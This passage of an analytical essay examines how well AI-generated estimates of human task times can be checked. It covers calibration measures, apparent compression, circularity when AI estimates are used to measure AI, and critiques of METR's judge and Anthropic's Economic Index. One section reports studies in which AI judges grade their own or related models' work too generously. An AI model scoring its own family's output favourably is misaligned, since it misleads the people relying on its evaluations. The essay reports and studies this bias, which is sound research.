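| Fix a date format | 15 min | 2.5 hours | 8 min |
| Add a column to a report | 30 min | 5 hours | 30 min |
| Speed up a slow search | 1 hour | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
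| Move the data to a new server | 4 hours | 40 hours | 2 hours 40 min |

Five measures cover most of what a reader would want to know:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio of estimate to measured time | 10 | 1 |
| Share of estimates within a factor of two | 0% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.90 |
| Log correlation | 1 | 0.93 |
| Slope of log measured time on log estimate | 1 | 1.02 |

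The median ratio shows bias. The share of estimates within a factor of two (or three) of the measured time shows how much one can trust a single estimate. Rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks, while log correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between their times. The slope comes from a line that predicts the logarithm of the measured time from the logarithm of the estimate. The same line corrects estimates from different datasets.

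Every estimate from model A is ten times too high, yet both of its correlations are perfect and higher than model B's. Its slope is also 1, because multiplying every estimate by ten shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. Estimates are calibrated only if the slope is 1 and the intercept is zero. Model A would be excellent for ranking tasks, and one timed task would be enough to correct its scale. In a study of time savings, though, its raw estimates would make a twofold speedup look twentyfold.

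Correlations also depend on how much the tasks differ in length. If an estimator's errors are typically a factor of 2.5 and the tasks' own times typically vary by a factor of two around their average, its log correlation will be about 0.60. On tasks spread evenly over the range of METR's original suite, from one second to 30 hours, errors of the same size would give 0.96. Comparing correlations from different datasets is therefore risky. The median ratio and the share of estimates within a factor of two don't have this problem.

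Even a perfect estimator would not match the measured times exactly, because people take different amounts of time on the same task. If individual times vary as much as METR estimates, an estimator that gave the correct typical time for every task would be within a factor of two of one person's time on only 63% of tasks, and within a factor of three on 84%. It would be within a factor of two of the geometric mean of four people's times on 92% of tasks. An estimator that is within a factor of two of single timings on 55% of tasks is therefore close to the 63% that a perfect estimator would reach.

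### Why calibrated estimates can look compressed

If 100 tickets all read "dates are wrong in the weekly report", and half take 15 minutes while the other half take four hours, a model can't tell from the text which are which. Its best estimate for each is the geometric mean, one hour. Grouping the tickets by measured time makes the model seem to overestimate the short ones and underestimate the long ones, both by a factor of four. Grouping them by estimate puts all 100 in one group, whose geometric mean time is one hour, matching the estimate.

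The same thing happens, less starkly, whenever an estimator has only part of the information it needs. A line fitted to the logarithms has a different slope depending on which quantity it predicts:

slope of estimate on measured time = *r* × (spread of estimates / spread of measured times)

slope of measured time on estimate = *r* × (spread of measured times / spread of estimates)

*r* is the log correlation, and the spreads are standard deviations of the logarithms. The product of the two slopes is *r*². If the estimates are calibrated, the slope of measured time on estimate is 1, so the slope of estimate on measured time is *r*². At a log correlation of 0.46, this second slope is only 0.21.

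The table shows what this looks like in a project where the typical task takes an hour. Every estimator in it is calibrated.

| Log correlation | Slope of estimate on measured time | Average estimate for tasks that took 7.5 minutes | Average estimate for tasks that took 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.21 | 39 min | 1.6 hours |
| 0.67 | 0.45 | 24 min | 2.5 hours |
| 0.83 | 0.69 | 14 min | 4.2 hours |
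| 0.95 | 0.90 | 9 min | 6.5 hours |

At 0.46, the estimator seems to be off by a factor of five at both ends of the range, but when it predicts 1.6 hours, tasks take 1.6 hours on average.

To test for real compression, the regression therefore has to run the other way, with measured time as the outcome. A slope above 1 means that the estimates vary too little for the information behind them, and a slope below 1 means that they vary too much. Trying to correct the estimates by inverting the line with the slope of 0.21 would raise them to the power of 4.7, turning an accurate estimate of 2 hours into 26 hours.

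### Estimates from a ticket's text

The largest published check of prompted estimates against logged working time is Anthropic's test on software tickets. It used 1,000 tickets from a collection of several thousand, each with a developer's initial estimate and the time that developers later logged. The results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the log correlation:

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Log correlation | Share of variation in log time explained |
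|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are "only slightly worse than software developers' own estimates". That is fair for rank correlation, where the gap is 0.06 and each figure has a sampling error of around 0.03, but not for log correlation. The gap there is 0.21, which is far too large to be chance on 1,000 tickets, and Claude's estimates explain less than half as much of the variation as the developers' do. The developers were probably better at recognizing the very short and very long tickets, which raises log correlation much more than rank correlation.

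Log correlation is the more relevant of the two for most uses of these estimates, because time horizons and savings factors depend on how much longer one task is than another, not just on which is longer.

Neither Claude nor the developers estimated individual tickets well. Even after the best linear correction, the typical error on a logarithmic scale would be only 11% smaller for Claude and 26% smaller for the developers than if they had given every ticket the same estimate.

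The developers may also have had an unfair advantage, because a developer who has promised to finish in four hours may work toward that number or round the logged time to it. Either habit would raise the correlation. Claude could have had an advantage too if its training data included some of these public tickets and their logged hours.

Ten examples with known times lowered the rank correlation by 0.05 and raised the log correlation by 0.02. Only comparing the median ratio with and without them would show whether the examples improved the scale of the estimates.

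Anthropic also found that Claude tended to overestimate overall, and that its estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. But Anthropic describes the compression as a function of the tickets' actual length, and calibrated estimators with log correlations of 0.46 and 0.67 would differ in the same way, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.45 respectively. The compression may therefore come partly or entirely from Claude's lack of information about the code.

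The cause of the apparent compression affects how to interpret the main study of Claude conversations. Claude's estimates in that study average 2 hours for management tasks and about half an hour for food preparation, and Anthropic suggests that the true gap between occupations may be larger because of the compression. That is right if Claude's estimates are really compressed. But if Claude only lacked information about individual tasks, the errors would largely cancel out within each occupation, and the estimated gap would not need to be widened.

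The ticket test is also only indirect evidence about the main study, in which Claude saw the finished work, reasoned before answering, and judged tasks ranging from legal drafting to lesson plans. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to validate the main study's estimates, which could be better or worse than the ticket estimates. Anthropic found higher correlations on the tickets for Sonnet 4.5 than for the older Sonnet 4, so current models may well do better on this test.

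### Agreement between prompts

Claude's estimates correlate at 0.89 to 0.93 across different wordings of Anthropic's prompt, but at only 0.46 with logged times. The higher correlations come from 1,800 conversations for which nobody had measured a time, so they show that the estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate. A rule that allowed one minute for every ten words in a conversation would give the same estimates under any wording of the prompt, even if those estimates were wrong.

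Low agreement between the two wordings would have shown that at least one set of estimates was wrong. Both sets could still be wrong despite the high agreement, because Claude will probably make the same mistakes about a task with both wordings.

Agreement between models from different companies is slightly better evidence, but those models were trained on much of the same text and can share its errors. Epoch AI's three models ranked pull requests by expected time in much the same order, but their estimates differed widely in scale, so at most one model's scale could have been right.

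### Estimates from finished work

Time estimates should be more accurate when they are based on the finished code than when they are based only on a ticket. METR compared estimates from its GPT-5 judge, which uses compressed transcripts of coding sessions, with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI. One staff member did the same for eight sessions using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The sessions included new features, bug fixes, refactoring and exploring unfamiliar code.

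The log correlation between the judge's estimates and the labels was 0.83. The estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the labels, with a few larger misses. Most estimates were higher than the labels.

The labels METR calls "ground truth" are themselves estimates, because nobody did any of the 34 tasks without AI to give a measured time. The check shows that the judge's estimates mostly match the staff's, but both could be wrong. The staff had just seen an agent solve each problem, which may have made the hard parts look easy. If people typically guess a third too low, a judge's estimate that is twice their guess is only about 33% too high.

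METR points out that 0.83 is higher than both the developers' 0.67 and Claude's 0.46 to 0.48 on the tickets. This comparison is weak, because the ticket figures are correlations with logged times and the sessions may have varied more in length. The 0.83 is also based on only 34 labels. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because so few people supplied the labels.

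Amy Deng, who ran the study, gives several reasons why the judge's estimates may be too long. Most concern what the judge counts as finished work. If a user closes a session without complaint, the judge tends to classify the agent's work as successful, although the user may have given up. Judging each session separately and failing to remove all of the agent's overhead also make the estimates longer.

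Another of Deng's reasons is that the judge and the staff estimated different people's times. The judge's prompt specifies an experienced engineer with full context, while the staff estimated their own times for the kind of work they specialize in. A specialist could need two hours for a job that takes a good generalist four. In that case both estimates would be right, and they would differ because the prompt specifies a different kind of worker.

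METR also asked several staff members at the end of the day how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. Every answer was below the method's central estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This fits with the judge overestimating, though the answers are again guesses. METR also compared the judge's daily totals for one person with the lines of code that person committed each day, which explained about 46% of the variation in the totals. This is some evidence that the totals follow real output, but some link is expected because the judge reads the code changes when it makes its estimates.

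Deng concludes that the method can distinguish a time savings factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but should not be treated as precise for any individual. The evidence supports about that much, but it doesn't show how well the judge separates successful work from failed work, which METR did not test directly. Deng proposes a stronger test, which is to run the judge on work from a randomized experiment and see whether it predicts the measured speed-up.

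### When the reference times are off

A model can also look inaccurate because the times used to check it measure something other than what it estimates. *BRIDGE* compared its method with prompted estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on two benchmarks. On the hacking challenges in Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Far fewer of their estimates fell between half and twice the recorded time than did those from the *BRIDGE* method.

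The recorded times are first-solve times, however, and the prompt asked about an experienced security researcher working alone, who would probably need several times as long as the winners. A good estimator should therefore have given estimates consistently above the recorded times. The two models may still have overestimated by more than this difference explains, but the results are poor evidence that they were wrong.

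The prompt probably also raised the estimates. It included a warning that challenges "often have rabbit holes that consume time", and its lowest reference range, for trivial challenges, was 5 to 20 minutes. Some Cybench challenges have first-solve times of less than five minutes, so a model that followed the prompt would almost inevitably have overestimated them.

On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates were compressed, varying little and barely separating the issues in the longer categories. But the researchers grouped the issues by the annotators' category, and even calibrated estimates made without seeing the code would look compressed when grouped this way. Grouping the issues by estimate instead, and checking which categories they came from, would show how much of the compression is real, though the reference would still be the annotators' guesses.

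Measured times for ordinary workers would make a better reference, and they are starting to appear outside software development. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in office programs, recruited 20 people to do its tasks without language models and timed them. At least two people did each task, and a third did it if the first two times were far apart. The benchmark's figure for each task is the average of the two shortest valid times.

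This rule guards against times inflated by breaks such as lunch, but it also removes people who are simply slow. If three people take one, two and four hours, the recorded time is 1.5 hours, although the median is two. An estimator that correctly predicted the median would appear to be a third too high on that task. Most estimators make much larger errors, so the dataset could still be a useful test for office work, provided the prompt asks how long a junior worker would take, as the benchmark does.

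### Models estimating their own running time

Several of these checks found overestimates, and models also overestimate how long they themselves will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gave four models 68 tasks, ranging from a trivial program to a regular expression engine. Each model predicted how many seconds it would need and was then timed doing the task. The runs took between 1 and 90 seconds.

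| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 orders tasks fairly well but gets the scale wrong. Its log correlation is almost the same as the developers' on the software tickets, but its typical estimate is six times too long. The two small open models underestimated, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

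These results provide little evidence about estimates for people. A model's running time depends on the hardware, the load on the server and how much the model writes, none of which it can look up in advance. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, the median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8, which the paper attributes to longer runs rather than better self-knowledge. Human times differ because the training data contain a great deal of writing about them. The paper states that models can estimate human times reasonably well, but none of its experiments tests this.

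The models' overestimates seem to fall between the time the models took and the time a person would need. Human times may have influenced the estimates, since the models often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. But if a model writes a regular expression engine in 90 seconds, a sixfold overestimate is nine minutes, and few people could write one that fast. A sixfold error in these estimates is therefore no reason to divide a model's estimates for people by six.

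One of the paper's smaller experiments is more relevant to human times. GPT-5 overestimated its running time by an average factor of 13.2 on five tasks. After it received feedback on one of its errors, the factor was 2.3 on five new tasks. The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because the tasks were different, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four. But the result suggests that a known time can correct the scale of a model's estimates. When Anthropic added ten examples, it measured correlations, which could not have detected this kind of benefit.

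### Timed tasks are the easier ones

A test on timed tasks shows how accurate an estimator is on tasks that somebody finished. A hacking challenge has a first-solve time only if a team solved it, and METR's baselines come from successful attempts. But tasks often need an estimate because nobody finished them. ErnestScribbler notes that METR's suite includes tasks that no human completed, which have rough estimates instead of measured times. Other tasks have no measured time because they were too long for anyone to pay for a baseline. The tasks without measured times therefore tend to be longer than the timed ones, and are probably harder even at the same length.

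Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026. In the newer suite, METR had timed people on only a few of the tasks longer than that. Most of the other long tasks have only experts' guesses, which also contain errors.

Good results on short tasks can hide bad ones on long tasks. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 timed tasks, 95 of which take less than eight hours. The model's estimates are within a factor of two of the measured times for 80% of those 95, but five times too high for the five longer tasks. Overall, 76% of its estimates are within a factor of two, which looks fine. If the researcher then uses the model on untimed tasks, most of which are long, its estimates for the long ones could all be five times too high.

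Checking the long tasks separately would help, but five are too few to estimate the model's bias precisely. If the model's errors are typically a factor of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval for its bias on five tasks extends by a factor of about three in each direction. An unbiased model could appear to be off by a factor of two or more. With 30 long tasks, the interval would shrink to a factor of 1.4 in each direction.

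The bias may be different on harder tasks. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the gap between the models' estimates and the author's guesses was much wider for high scores than for low ones, so a check that used only the low scores would have missed most of it. The gap could also come from errors in the author's guesses.

When researchers break down results by length, they should sort the tasks by estimated time. Sorting by measured time would bring back the apparent compression, and it can't be done for the untimed tasks. Sorting by estimated time is more useful because it shows how long people take on tasks that the model puts at, say, 8 to 16 hours. If no timed task has an estimate that long, the test provides no direct evidence about the model's longer estimates.

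Time limits can also make the measured times of long tasks too short. If an eight-hour limit reduces the recorded time of a 16-hour task to 5.2 hours, a correct estimate of 16 hours will look about three times too high, and an estimate of 5 hours will look nearly exact.

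## Circularity when AI estimates are used to measure AI

An estimator can match measured times fairly well and still distort a measurement of AI, if it gives longer times to the tasks that AI models find hard. Circularity means that the estimated times depend on the AI abilities they are used to measure. It can arise in five ways:

- The same model, or a close relative, estimates the times and attempts the tasks.
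- The estimator sees AI attempts at the tasks.
- The estimator learned the published times of the test tasks during training.
- One model supplies both the time and the verdict on whether the AI succeeded.
- Researchers replace the estimator with a newer model between editions of a series.

### Why circular estimates can fit better

Suppose an AI system is good with text and poor with images, while people find both about equally easy. It attempts four invented tasks many times each:

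| Task | Measured time | Estimated time | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two customer lists | 1 hour | 15 min | 89% |
| Fix a page layout from screenshots | 1 hour | 4 hours | 33% |
| Write a reader for a documented file format | 4 hours | 1 hour | 67% |
| Redraw a dashboard to match a sketch | 4 hours | 16 hours | 11% |

The estimator is a similar AI model that judges a task's length partly by how hard the task would be for itself. It underestimates the times for the text tasks by a factor of four and overestimates those for the visual tasks by the same factor.

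Yet a curve with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope β of 1 exactly fits the success rate and estimated time in every row. No curve can fit the measured times exactly, because the two one-hour tasks have success rates of 89% and 33%. Measured time accounts for only 20% of the variation in the log-odds of success, compared with 100% for estimated time. A researcher without measured times could easily take the perfect fit as evidence that the estimates are right, although their log correlation with the measured times is only 0.45.

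The overall horizon happens to be correct here because the errors on the two kinds of task cancel out. When each kind is fitted separately, the AI system's horizon by measured time is 8 hours on text tasks and 30 minutes on visual ones, but by estimated time it is 2 hours on both. The circular estimates hide this sixteenfold difference in ability, and the matching horizons would look like further confirmation.

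Researchers can test for this on tasks with measured times by comparing the AI's success rate on tasks whose times the estimator overestimated with its success rate on tasks whose times it underestimated. In the example, the AI succeeds on 22% of the first group and 78% of the second, although each group contains one short and one long task. If the estimator's errors were unrelated to AI ability, the two rates would be similar. The test needs several timings per task. If the only person timed was unusually fast, a longer estimate may be correct, and the AI may fail more often because the task really is longer than the measured time.

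### When the estimator also attempts the tasks

A model might rate a task as harder for people when the model itself does the task badly. The available evidence, which comes from exam questions rather than working times, suggests that this link is real but fairly weak. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models predict how hard questions from medical, English and college admission tests were for students, and then answer the questions. In pairs of one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 had the highest figure, at 67%. The models could see the correct answers when they made their ratings, which may have weakened the link.

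Models also seem to hold separate information about what is hard for people and what is hard for themselves. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity before it answers. They used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems whose difficulty for students was known. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer and solved more problems, the difficulty the probe predicted for the model moved further from the difficulty for students.

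*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports a similar gap, with correlations of 0.88 for human difficulty and 0.58 for difficulty derived from AI attempts, though on different sets of problems. A model may therefore have the information it needs to estimate human times without confusing them with how hard the tasks are for the model itself. These experiments do not show which information it uses when someone asks for a number of hours.

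Researchers can test whether their findings depend on one model family by having models from several companies estimate times for the same tasks, then fitting every AI system's results to each set of estimates. If Claude's results fit Claude's estimates best and GPT's results fit GPT's estimates best, each model's estimates probably reflect its own family's strengths and weaknesses.

Estimates that pass that test may still depend on what AI models in general find hard. Li and colleagues found that the stronger models agreed with one another more than with the students. The average rank correlation between a model's ratings and the students' results was 0.28. Rankings based on which models answered each question correctly did about as badly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 across the four tests. On the medical exam, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions that students found hardest.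 A second AI estimator would probably share many of these misjudgments, so only a comparison with human times can reveal them. *BRIDGE* depends on what AI models find hard by design, since it infers times from AI results and takes its scale from METR's tasks.

Describing the worker carefully in the prompt may not help much either. When Li and colleagues told models to answer questions as a weak student would, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. A model that cannot lower its performance to match a weak student's may also be poor at predicting where a typical developer would get stuck.

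### When the estimator sees AI attempts

A transcript shows an estimator what the work involved, but it also shows how well the AI did. A task looks longer if the transcript contains twenty failed test runs than if the AI solves it cleanly on the first try. If the estimator reacts to this, it will give longer times to the tasks that the AI fails, and the link between task length and failure will look stronger than it is.

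The error can also go the other way. Anthropic's prompt for conversations asks how long a professional would need for "the tasks done by the Assistant". If a user requests an eight-hour job and Claude gives up after an hour's worth of work, the literal answer is one hour. The failure is counted against one-hour tasks instead of eight-hour ones. Enough cases like this would make Claude look worse on short tasks and better on long ones, which would flatten the curve.

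A direct test uses tasks that an AI system has sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The estimator receives a successful transcript of each task in one session and a failed transcript in another. The task takes a human the same time either way, so any consistent gap between the estimates comes from the difference between the transcripts.

### WeirdML's score thresholds

The input to the WeirdML estimators also included AI attempts, as scored programs. To check the resulting horizons, the benchmark's author fitted separate curves to GPT-5's results at low scores (25% and 50%), a medium score (70%) and high scores (90% and 95%). If human time accounted for everything that makes a task hard for AI, the three curves would give the same horizon.

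With the models' raw estimates, GPT-5's horizon was shorter at high scores than at low ones. The author thought these estimates were too long at high scores and corrected them using personal guesses for three tasks. The correction moved the three curves further apart, so the raw estimates gave the more consistent result.

Circularity could explain this. For a score that AI models rarely reach, the estimators had few or no example programs, and their prompt included an instruction to give a very large time if a score seemed impossible. Both would lengthen the estimates where AI does badly and bring the three horizons closer together, as in the invented example with text and images.

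At least three other explanations are possible. The author's guesses may be too short at high scores, in which case the correction created the extra gap. The gap may also be real. One task might need a single clever idea to reach 95%, while another needs a lot of routine code to reach 50%. A person could take equally long on both, but an AI model would do much better on the routine one. The author expects measured human times might show such a gap too. Finally, fitting a curve to results that are nearly all successes or nearly all failures can bias the horizon, and the low and high groups were close to those extremes.

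The threshold comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, so the raw estimates' greater consistency is weak evidence that they are accurate. Running the prompts again without the AI programs would show how much those programs affected the times. Timing how long several people take to reach a low score and a high score on a few tasks would test the author's guesses as well.

### When the estimator has read the answers

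Benchmark creators have published many of the times used to check estimators, such as the annotators' categories for SWE-bench Verified and the first-solve times for Cybench. A model trained after publication may have memorized these times, in which case it will do better on the check than on tasks that nobody has timed. For example, if an estimator gets 40% of new tasks within a factor of two and has memorized the exact times of half the test tasks, it would score 70% on the test.

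Researchers who study how models represent difficulty already guard against this kind of leakage. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a difficulty-labeled set of mathematics problems that came out after Qwen2.5, the main model in its experiments. Lugoloobi and colleagues split their programming problems by each model's release date. Researchers could check time estimates the same way, by comparing an estimator's accuracy on tasks whose times appeared before its release with its accuracy on similar tasks whose times appeared later. The two groups should cover the same range of task lengths, as in any comparison of correlations.

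Another test is to change how much work a familiar task involves. If a published task asks for a program that reads one file format, a researcher can ask for six formats and leave the rest of the text unchanged. An estimator that works out the time should then give a clearly higher estimate, while one that relies on a remembered figure may give nearly the same estimate as before.

Leakage could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's software tickets, since the newer model may have seen more of them, or more discussion of them, in training.

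### One model for both the time and the verdict

When the same model reads a transcript to estimate the time and judge success, one impression can affect both answers. Suppose that 200 conversations all involve two-hour jobs. Half contain a lot of technical vocabulary, which makes the work look complicated, but Claude's actual success rate is 60% in both halves. The model estimates four hours for the technical-sounding jobs and marks 50% as successes. It estimates one hour for the others and marks 70% as successes. A chart of these answers would show success falling with length and a 50% horizon of four hours, even though the jobs are equally long and Claude succeeds equally often in both halves.

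To avoid this, researchers can get the verdict from another source, such as automatic tests or human graders. If that is too expensive for the whole dataset, people can grade a random sample at each estimated length. The judge's average error matters less for this test than whether that error changes with length, because a changing error alters the slope of the curve.

AI judges may also be too generous to their own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several recent studies that found judges favoring models from their own family, and one that found them favoring models that behave similarly. The size of the effect varies a great deal:

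- *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for the quality of the answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too high, and GPT and Claude judges favored their relatives. Llama and Mistral judges did not favor relatives, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.
- *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one set of hard questions, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%.
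- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose the work of smaller models from their own families 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. A Qwen judge chose its own family's work 2.8 points less often.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some preference for their own output in all the judges it tested, which handle images as well as text.

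This evidence also applies when a model judges whether a task was completed successfully, since that is a judgment of quality too. If the judge passes too much of its own family's work, the family's measured time horizon will be too long. The bias can also determine which of two similar models ranks higher, since in *Play Favorites* it was about as large as the difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

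None of these experiments collected time estimates, so it is unknown whether the preference carries over to them. An estimator that favored its own family would give longer times, because both a success and a failure look better on a longer task. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of training as possible sources of the preference. A preference for a familiar style could easily raise a grade, but there is no obvious reason for it to lengthen a time estimate. To test this, Claude and GPT could each complete the same tasks, and both could then estimate how long a human would have taken to produce each set of finished work. If each gave longer times for its own family's work, the preference would carry over.

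### The January 2026 Economic Index

Several of these problems could affect a chart in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) that plots Claude's success rate against the estimated human time for different types of work. The chart uses the million Claude.ai conversations and million API records from November 2025 described earlier. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and extending the fitted line beyond the data gave a 50% point of about 19 hours. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 2 hours.

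Claude supplied nearly everything in the chart:

| Part of the chart | Who supplied it | How Anthropic checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| Human time | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the transcript | An earlier test on software tickets, without transcripts |
| Success | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the transcript | Human ratings of a small set of conversations, plus internal and synthetic API data |

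The researchers aimed for what they call directional accuracy, meaning that higher ratings should go with higher true values even if the numbers are off. To check the success ratings on Claude.ai, they compared Claude's verdicts with a researcher's on conversations where users had given feedback. Claude's ratings matched the human ones better with a simple prompt than with a detailed one. The researchers acknowledge that these conversations and the API test data do not fully represent real use. They give no agreement rate in the chapter that describes the checks.

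The ticket test shows whether Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, and the human ratings show whether it can recognize success. The chart also requires errors in the two estimates to be unrelated, but nobody tested that.

Appel and colleagues warn readers not to treat any of their measures as exact. They say their figures differ from METR's because people on Claude.ai can split a job into steps and correct Claude as they go, and because users bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Both explanations are plausible, and the first fits the longer horizon on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues do not discuss whether the shared estimator contributed to the gap.

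The 3.5-hour figure also depends on how the records are weighted. Across all API records, the average success rate was 49% and the average estimated time was 1.7 hours. A standard straight line fitted to individual records passes through these averages, so if it slopes downward, it crosses 50% before 1.7 hours. The published line is higher, probably because it counts each type of task once, whether that type appears in 100 records or 100,000. It therefore describes the average type of task, but most API use falls into a few common types with lower success rates.

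Both lines are shallow, so small errors in Claude's verdicts can shift the 50% points a lot. The API line falls by about three percentage points per hour. If Claude's verdicts were five points too generous at every length, the true 50% point would be about 2 hours instead of 3.5. The Claude.ai line falls by only about one point per hour, so with the same error its true 50% point would be about 14 hours instead of 19.

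Circularity of the kind in the first example would make success fall steeply and neatly with estimated time, but the chart doesn't show this. The log-odds of success fell by about 0.6 between the shortest and longest API tasks, which differ roughly tenfold in length. The corresponding drop was 1.08 in METR's data and only 0.27 in the study by Mertens and colleagues, where workers supplied both the times and the verdicts. A shallow slope therefore seems normal for everyday work and doesn't need a shared estimator to explain it. But errors may be canceling out, since a shared impression of complexity would steepen the line, while noisy times and half-finished jobs would flatten it.

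The chart is reasonable evidence that Claude succeeds less often on longer work. It is weak evidence for the 3.5-hour figure and weaker evidence for the 19-hour figure. Anthropic could test the chart at modest cost on the 1,800 conversations from its earlier study, whose users agreed to share them for research. People would grade Claude's success, a model from another company would estimate the times, and the researchers would redraw the line from those results.

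The same estimates affect a more prominent result. Anthropic had calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. When Appel and colleagues multiplied the time savings by the success rates, the figure fell to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. Claude estimated both the time savings and the success rates, so the adjustment for unreliable work depends on how accurately Claude judges its own reliability.

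### Replacing the estimator in a series

Anthropic publishes the Economic Index several times a year, and the model used to classify conversations can change between editions. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the previous edition used Sonnet 4. They write that such changes tend to have modest effects. A modest effect can still matter when the trend being measured is small.

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the average human time for Claude.ai conversations had fallen by about two minutes, and interpreted this as a sign that people were bringing slightly simpler tasks. Two minutes is about 1% of the January average of 3.1 hours, so a new estimator whose answers were 1% shorter would have produced the same result. The difference was statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance in sampling conversations. Anthropic's dataset notes describe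 the March release as an "updated analysis with Opus 4.5/4.6", which could refer to the models people used, the classifier, or both.

The units can change too. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. As Claude Code's share of API traffic grows, the average estimated time could fall even if developers' jobs stay the same length. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling. Anthropic said in January that it would track the 50% success point in later reports, but the main texts of the March and June editions do not update it. If a later edition does, readers will need to know whether the estimator and the units are still the same.

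Upgrading the estimator could bias a trend in either direction. If a stronger estimator notices more shortcuts, its times will be shorter, and AI progress will look slower than it is. If it is better at recognizing very long tasks, their times will rise and progress will look faster. Newer models aren't always better at judging how hard tasks are for people. In the exam study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with students' results, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

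In Epoch AI's comparison, the highest of three models' estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest, so switching from one of those models to another could shift a horizon by that factor. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, a 2.5-fold shift equals almost six months of apparent progress or decline.

To avoid this, researchers can run the old and new estimators on the same sample for one edition and report the typical ratio between their estimates at each task length. If the old estimator gives 3 hours where the new one gives 2.4, multiplying the new estimates for tasks of that length by 1.25 keeps the series on one scale. A single overall ratio isn't enough if the estimators differ more on long tasks than on short ones.

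### When a shared estimator can still rank tasks

Even if the estimates only need to put tasks in roughly the right order, whether they do depends on how much the tasks differ in length. With fourfold errors, the log correlation between estimated and measured times would be 0.92 across the full range of METR's original suite, but only about 0.40 for tasks between one and eight hours. A shared estimator is therefore quite good at separating tasks that take minutes from those that take days, but much less useful for ordering tasks near a current model's horizon.

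Ranking AI systems is easier than ranking tasks if every system attempts the same tasks and the times stay fixed. A system that succeeds more often than another on every task ranks higher whatever the times are. The ranking is less reliable when systems have different strengths. In the example, a system that is good with images would get credit for tasks of 4 and 16 hours that took people only 1 and 4 hours. A new model that improved mainly on images would also make the trend jump too far.

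A trend based on a shared estimator is most trustworthy when the tasks, the estimator and the material it is given stay the same, and tests or people determine what counts as success. The Economic Index can't keep the tasks the same, because users choose them and may bring harder ones as Claude improves. Appel and colleagues point out that their chart might therefore show no improvement even when the model gets better.

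## How errors in the times change the final result

An estimator that is typically wrong by a factor of two can double an AI system's measured time horizon, leave it almost unchanged, or change how fast horizons seem to grow, depending on how its errors vary from task to task. The examples below assume an AI system with a true 50% horizon of 4 hours and a true 80% horizon of 1 hour, which corresponds to a slope β of 1. They also assume that the horizons of the best systems double every 4 months.

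### The same factor on every task

If every estimate is *k* times the true time *t*, then log estimate = log *k* + log *t*. The success curve shifts by log *k* and keeps its shape, so both horizons become *k* times longer. With *k* = 2, horizons of 4 hours and 1 hour become 8 hours and 2 hours. The doubling time is still 4 months, but each milestone appears to arrive 4 months earlier than it does.

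### Compression

Estimates are compressed if they vary less than the true times:

log estimate = *a* + *b* · log *t*, with *b* below 1

(Here *b* turns true times into estimates. The *b* in the earlier correction formula does the reverse.) Solving for log *t* and putting the result into the success curve gives

success probability = σ((β/*b*)(*a* + *b* · log *h* − log estimate))

The probability is 50% when log estimate equals *a* + *b* · log *h*, so a true horizon *h* reads as e^*a* × *h*^*b*.

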